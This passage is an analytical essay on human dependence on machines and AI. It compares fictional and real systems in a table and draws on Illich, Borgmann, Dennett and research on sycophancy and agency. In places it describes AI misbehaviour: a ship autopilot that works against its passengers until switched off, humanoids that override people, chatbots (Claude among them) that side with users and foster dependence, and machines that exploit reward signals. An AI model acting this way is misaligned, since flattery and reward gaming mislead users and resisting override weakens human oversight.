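| Case | Kind of machine | If it stops | Can people tell when it is wrong? | Could they relearn in time? | Is there a real alternative? | Can it, or whoever runs it, act against them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson's humanoids | Capable, with judgement | People on long-served planets may starve | Yes, until surgery | In Two Rivers, yes; elsewhere, often not | No | Yes |
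| Asimov's Machines | Capable, with judgement | The economy runs less well | No | Managers still have their skills | Human planning, which did worse | Yes |
| Banks's Minds | Capable, with judgement | Ships and Orbitals probably fail | Other Minds can | No | Leaving, if a Mind agrees | Yes, though they seldom do |
| Campbell's Machine | Capable, with judgement | Many people die | Seldom | Only a few hobbyists | The hobbyists' gardens and workshops | Yes |
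| Forster's Machine | Capable, probably without judgement | Nearly everyone dies | At first, then they get used to the faults | No | The surface, while people have respirators | The Committee can |
| The ship in *WALL-E* | Capable, with judgement | The passengers would die | Only after the plant arrives | Yes, while the ship feeds them | Earth, once plants grow there | Yes, until the captain switches off the autopilot |
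| Dacey's Automatic Nanny | Convenient, without judgement | Edmund doesn't grow normally | An infant can't | Never fully | People working through mechanical arms | No |
| Pocket computers in "The Feeling of Power" | Convenient, without judgement | Hardly anyone can calculate | Only Aub might | Yes, in about a week | Aub's method | No |
| School calculators | Convenient, without judgement | Sums take longer | Often, but few check | Yes | Pencil and paper | No |
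| Satellite navigation | Usually convenient, without judgement | Drivers ask the way; Arctic travellers may die | Often, in a familiar place | Near home, yes; in a snowstorm, no | Maps, signs and other people | Its operators could withdraw it |
| The electricity grid | Capable, without judgement | Heating, trains and phones fail | Breakdowns, yes; hidden weaknesses, rarely | No skill replaces it | Generators and neighbouring grids | Its operators could cut people off |
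| Satellite timing | Capable, without judgement | Phone networks may fail within hours | Not if a false time looks plausible | No skill replaces it | Other clocks, where they exist | Its operators could withdraw it |
| Airline autopilots | Convenient until an emergency, without judgement | Pilots must take over at once | Usually | Not during the flight | The pilots, if they are in practice | No |
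| AI in colonoscopy | Convenient for experienced doctors, with judgement | Doctors may miss more growths for a while | Usually | Probably | Searching without it | Not directly |
| Chatbots for schoolwork | Convenient, with judgement | Exam marks may fall | Often not | Probably, given time | Teachers and books | Their makers can change them |
| AI that writes code | Convenient for experts, with judgement | Work slows down | Experts, better than beginners | Experts, soon; beginners, slowly | Experienced programmers, while they last | Its makers can change or withdraw it |
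| Chatbots for personal decisions | Convenient, with judgement | Some people lose their only confidant | Often not | Usually | Friends, for most people | Their makers can shape the advice |
| AI in a benefits office | Depends on the staff, with judgement | Payments stop if the caseworkers have gone | Only practised caseworkers | Not quickly | Caseworkers, if the office kept them | The office can use it against claimants |

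### Harm from stopping and harm from working

Most of the convenient machines in the table do harm mainly when they stop working. People are then slower, or lost for a while, and a fallback such as pencil and paper solves the problem. The grid and satellite timing also do harm mainly by stopping, but no skill can replace them, so the fallback has to be another machine.

Capable machines with judgement can do harm without malfunctioning. The humanoids were working perfectly when they took away Aurora's needles. A fallback is of little use in such cases, because people use one only when they know something is wrong and are free to switch.

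Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims a day in a benefits office that opens 250 days a year. It breaks down on two of those days, and on the others it gets one claim in a hundred wrong. A perfect fallback would handle the 2,000 claims that arrive during the breakdowns, but it would not correct the 2,480 wrong decisions the AI made on the other days unless somebody noticed them.

Several cases don't fit the pattern. Satellite timing involves no judgement, yet a false signal does harm while everything seems to work. The calculator that LaCour and colleagues rigged also did harm while seeming to work, although nearly all the students could have done the subtraction themselves. Chatbots that people consult about their relationships are conveniences for most users, yet they did harm by agreeing too readily.

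Other cases are exceptions in the opposite direction. Campbell's Machine is capable and has judgement, but it killed people by leaving. The ship's autopilot in *WALL-E* worked against the passengers until the captain reached the off switch. In the benefits office, the people at risk are the claimants, who neither use the AI nor chose it. The caseworkers who could overrule it may not want to.

So it seems more accurate to say that a machine is dangerous while it is working if people don't notice its mistakes or can't overrule it. Capable machines with judgement usually meet both conditions, which is why the pattern mostly holds. People also miss a convenient machine's mistakes because they have stopped looking, but that is easier to fix, since an employer can plant errors to check whether staff notice them. Nobody could do this with a Machine whose answers are beyond human understanding, because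 they wouldn't know how to write a wrong one.

### How a convenience becomes a necessity

People can become unable to do without a machine that began as a convenience, even if they forget none of their skills. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called this a radical monopoly. An ordinary monopoly limits people to one brand. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water. A monopoly is radical when one type of product becomes the only way to meet a need, so people can no longer meet it by their own efforts.

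Illich's main example is the car. Suppose everyone in a town can walk to the shops in ten minutes. Some people buy cars, and the shops move to cheaper land five miles out, with parking. The walk now takes more than an hour and a half, so people who never wanted a car have to get one, even though they can walk as well as before.

In Mexico, a generation before Illich wrote, families held the wake, funeral and dinner themselves and needed outsiders only to dig the grave and bless the body. The first funeral homes had trouble finding customers because people knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold complete packages, and legislators then began to make using an undertaker compulsory.

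Illich also explains why people rarely object in time. Each driver thinks that one more car makes no difference. As a result, many more people oppose cars than oppose driving them. Consumer campaigns can increase dependence, because people who trust their cars more rely on them more. Campaigns for safer chatbots might well have the same effect.

Illich was a poor forecaster. He wrote that feeding people in poor countries would guarantee more starvation by 1985, but the world's food supply grew faster than its population. He also conceded that nobody can define an intolerable monopoly in advance, so people have to argue over each case. But the mechanism he described doesn't depend on his forecasts. It is the reason to test whether alternatives still exist separately from whether people still have the skill, because practice won't bring the shops back.

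*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) applies the idea to digital technology and claims that people in Western societies can hardly deal with the state without it. This is true for people whose tax office has closed its counter, but exaggerated for those who can still go to one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can increase people's autonomy if it remains a tool for specific problems rather than becoming an agent that decides for them. This might protect their decisions, but it wouldn't rule out a radical monopoly, because the cars in Illich's account created one without making any decisions for people.

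In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, the philosopher Albert Borgmann (1984) compares a wood stove with central heating. The stove provided warmth, but it also gave everyone in the house a job. The father cut the wood, the mother built the fire and the children kept the firebox full. Central heating supplies only the warmth. Borgmann calls what people want from a device its "commodity" and whatever produces it the "machinery". In his "device paradigm", the commodity becomes ever easier to get while the machinery shrinks or disappears from view.

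Since people care only about the commodity, engineers can replace all the machinery without disturbing anyone. Borgmann's example is a watch, which tells the time whether it contains a spring or a quartz crystal. People can therefore move from a machine they could mend to one they couldn't without noticing. He points out that microcircuits are too small and dense to repair, even for someone who fully understands them. Better technical education would thus help only partly.

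Borgmann's account helps explain why people so often can't tell that a machine is going wrong, because the signs are in the machinery and they see only the commodity it delivers. He admits, though, that people often found the stove a burden. The mother who lit it on winter mornings might gladly have given up its deeper meaning.

### Machines with more authority than competence

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, an essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the real danger is giving authority to machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards". This is nearly the opposite of the worry about brilliant machines that nobody can overrule. Each step towards giving machines this authority makes sense when people take it. They use calculators for arithmetic and GPS for navigation. Then diagnostic systems become more reliable than doctors, and a doctor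 who overrules one risks a lawsuit.

Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thought to machines, provided that people don't deceive themselves about the machines and somehow keep their own skills. He thought it was very hard not to be deceived. People have credited programs with too much understanding at least since Eliza, an early chatbot.

Dennett's argument can apply to clever machines too, because it requires only that people let a machine judge more than it can. "Clueless" is still a poor description of AI systems that now write much of their makers' software. Claude had heard only one side when it called users' partners narcissists, so a lack of intelligence was hardly the problem.

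The doctor in Dennett's essay, by contrast, is right to defer to the diagnostic system if it is more reliable than she is. The harm comes later, if the system starts to fail and no doctor is left who would notice. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, describes the remedies in one of Dennett's later books. Dennett wants people to ridicule needlessly human touches such as perky voices. He also wants the law to make advertisers list a system's shortcomings, as drug companies list side effects, and to send makers who conceal them to prison. These measures might reduce misplaced trust, but they would not preserve the doctor's skills, and makers can list only the shortcomings they know about.

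### What good care would look like

Some people will always need care, and machines may provide more of it. In 2018 the Japanese government predicted a shortage of 370,000 carers by 2025. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Brian Christian (2025) quotes that forecast and asks how far AI already resembles a carer.

Christian traces three ways of getting a machine to do what people want. Engineers first wrote numerical rewards for good behaviour, which machines learned to exploit. Children exploit rewards too. An economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet found her force-feeding him water. Engineers then had machines infer people's goals by watching them, much as a toddler will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. More recently, engineers have asked people to choose between two answers and trained chatbots to produce the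 kind people prefer. Christian thinks each method has brought AI closer to a caring relationship, though it still falls well short of one.

Christian argues that Forster's Machine fails as a carer because the authorities kill strong babies who wouldn't suit its way of life, whereas good carers accept people as they are. The Machine also leaves people unable to look after one another. In Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950), an automatic house does everything for a family. When the father removes the machine that paints pictures, his son objects because he doesn't want to learn to paint, only to "look and listen and smell". Christian concludes that true care must help people to care for each other and, eventually, to need no care.

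Good carers also refuse things, and Christian suggests several reasons a machine might do the same. A carer may have wishes of her own, such as not wanting a child to be electrocuted. She may be acting for the person's future self, for the more important of two conflicting wishes, or for what is simply good for them. But Williamson's humanoids could cite all of these reasons. They differ from a good parent mainly because their refusals never prepare anyone to manage alone. That test doesn't help when someone is dying and won't become independent, and Christian accepts that care for them can keep only some of the spirit of care that prepares people to manage alone. A dying person would still need someone with the power to overrule the machine.

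Rousse builds on Christian's comparison by separating catering from caring. A machine that caters gives people what they ask for, while one that cares supports the skills people use to find out what matters to them and act on it. Suppose a woman is unhappy at work and asks an assistant for a resignation letter. A catering assistant would write it, while a caring one might ask what has changed and help her put the problem into words she could take to her manager. Rousse thinks that present systems overwhelmingly cater, and that enough catering would leave people with nothing that really matters to them, which he considers worse than losing know-how.

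But the woman may have thought about it for a year and want only the letter. An assistant that treated every request as a chance for personal growth would be tiresome. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how far assistants support people's control over their own lives, similarly acknowledges that experienced users may reasonably prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question.

Asking users won't show whether an assistant serves their interests or only pleases them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people talked to an AI about a conflict with another person. Some used an AI that took their side, and others used one that didn't. Those whose AI took their side trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict.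 This may be partly because that AI mentioned the other person less often.

### Could anyone measure a loss of care?

Rousse admits in a short introduction to his paper that the thesis "floats at a pretty high level of generality". Researchers can measure some related things, including how AI systems behave. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and another model judged the conversations. Guiding a student towards her own solution counted as good, and doing the task for her without teaching her anything counted as harmful. The models showed good behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of the tests for that. When human experts reviewed a sample, the majority agreed with the judging model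 in 83.3 per cent of cases.

*HumanAgencyBench* found that assistants give low to moderate support to people's agency, and its results suggest that training them to follow instructions works against that support. This fits Rousse's complaint about catering. But a simulated teenager can't lose a capacity to care that it never had, and neither benchmark can show what happens to real people.

The closest evidence about real people may come from a study in which Liu and colleagues let people skip fraction problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem probably meant that someone couldn't be bothered with it. In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers later skipped 13 per cent of the problems they had to do alone. Those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent, and those who had never had AI skipped 7 per cent. The groups had skipped at similar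 rates beforehand, but people weren't randomly assigned to them. The result also may not extend to things people care about more, since someone who gives up on fractions in an online study may still care a great deal about her children.

A better test would follow people for longer. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether repeated help leaves users more or less able to act alone. Researchers could extend this to Rousse's skills by randomly assigning people either an assistant that caters to them or one that makes them do part of the work. After a year, each person could describe a problem at work without help, and judges who didn't know which assistant the person had used could decide whether a colleague would understand the description. Friends and colleagues could report whether the participants had kept their promises.

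Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. If each person made one recorded promise, and the catering assistant reduced the share who kept it from 60 to 50 per cent, a trial with about 390 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

The trial would measure how well people put their concerns into words and keep their promises. Measuring whether things still strike them as important would be much harder. Researchers couldn't score what people care about, because Rousse treats care as morally neutral and says that drug cartels have it too. They would have to ask people how much things matter to them, and people whose concerns had faded slowly might not notice the change, as Vashti stopped noticing the sigh in her music. A trial could therefore refute some parts of the claim, but not yet the most alarming part.

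### Dependence as the normal state of affairs

Few city dwellers could grow their own food or set a broken bone, yet most live better than people who had to do these things themselves. An article in The Conversation argues that this dependence is as old as farming. People who specialise get better at one thing and worse at others, so they need one another more. Machines extend this dependence by building skills into devices, so that almost anyone can now take their own blood pressure. On this view, technology has made individuals both dumber and smarter, and has made people collectively smarter.

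Borgmann's complaint about hidden machinery looks weaker when applied to a blood pressure monitor, because someone with high blood pressure gains far more from using the monitor than she loses by not understanding it. The article also concedes that a breakdown does more damage when people depend on more machines.

People who depend on one another have protections that they may not have with a machine. A farmer needs a doctor and the doctor needs food, so each has a reason to treat the other decently. A patient can also ask for a second opinion or go to court. A machine more capable than any person might not depend on its users for anything, and a second opinion might come from another copy of the same machine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't disempower people if they keep effective rights to decide, other options, and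 institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The claim that people are collectively smarter also assumes that somebody still has each skill. If every doctor relied on a diagnostic system that no doctor could check, people could use the system's knowledge without having it themselves.

The Conversation reports that the US Naval Academy has started teaching officers to navigate by sextant again, partly in case an attacker interferes with GPS and partly to give them a better feel for what their computers are doing. An officer with a sextant can navigate if GPS stops working and can also detect a large error in the position it gives. There is no equivalent instrument for checking a machine like Asimov's.
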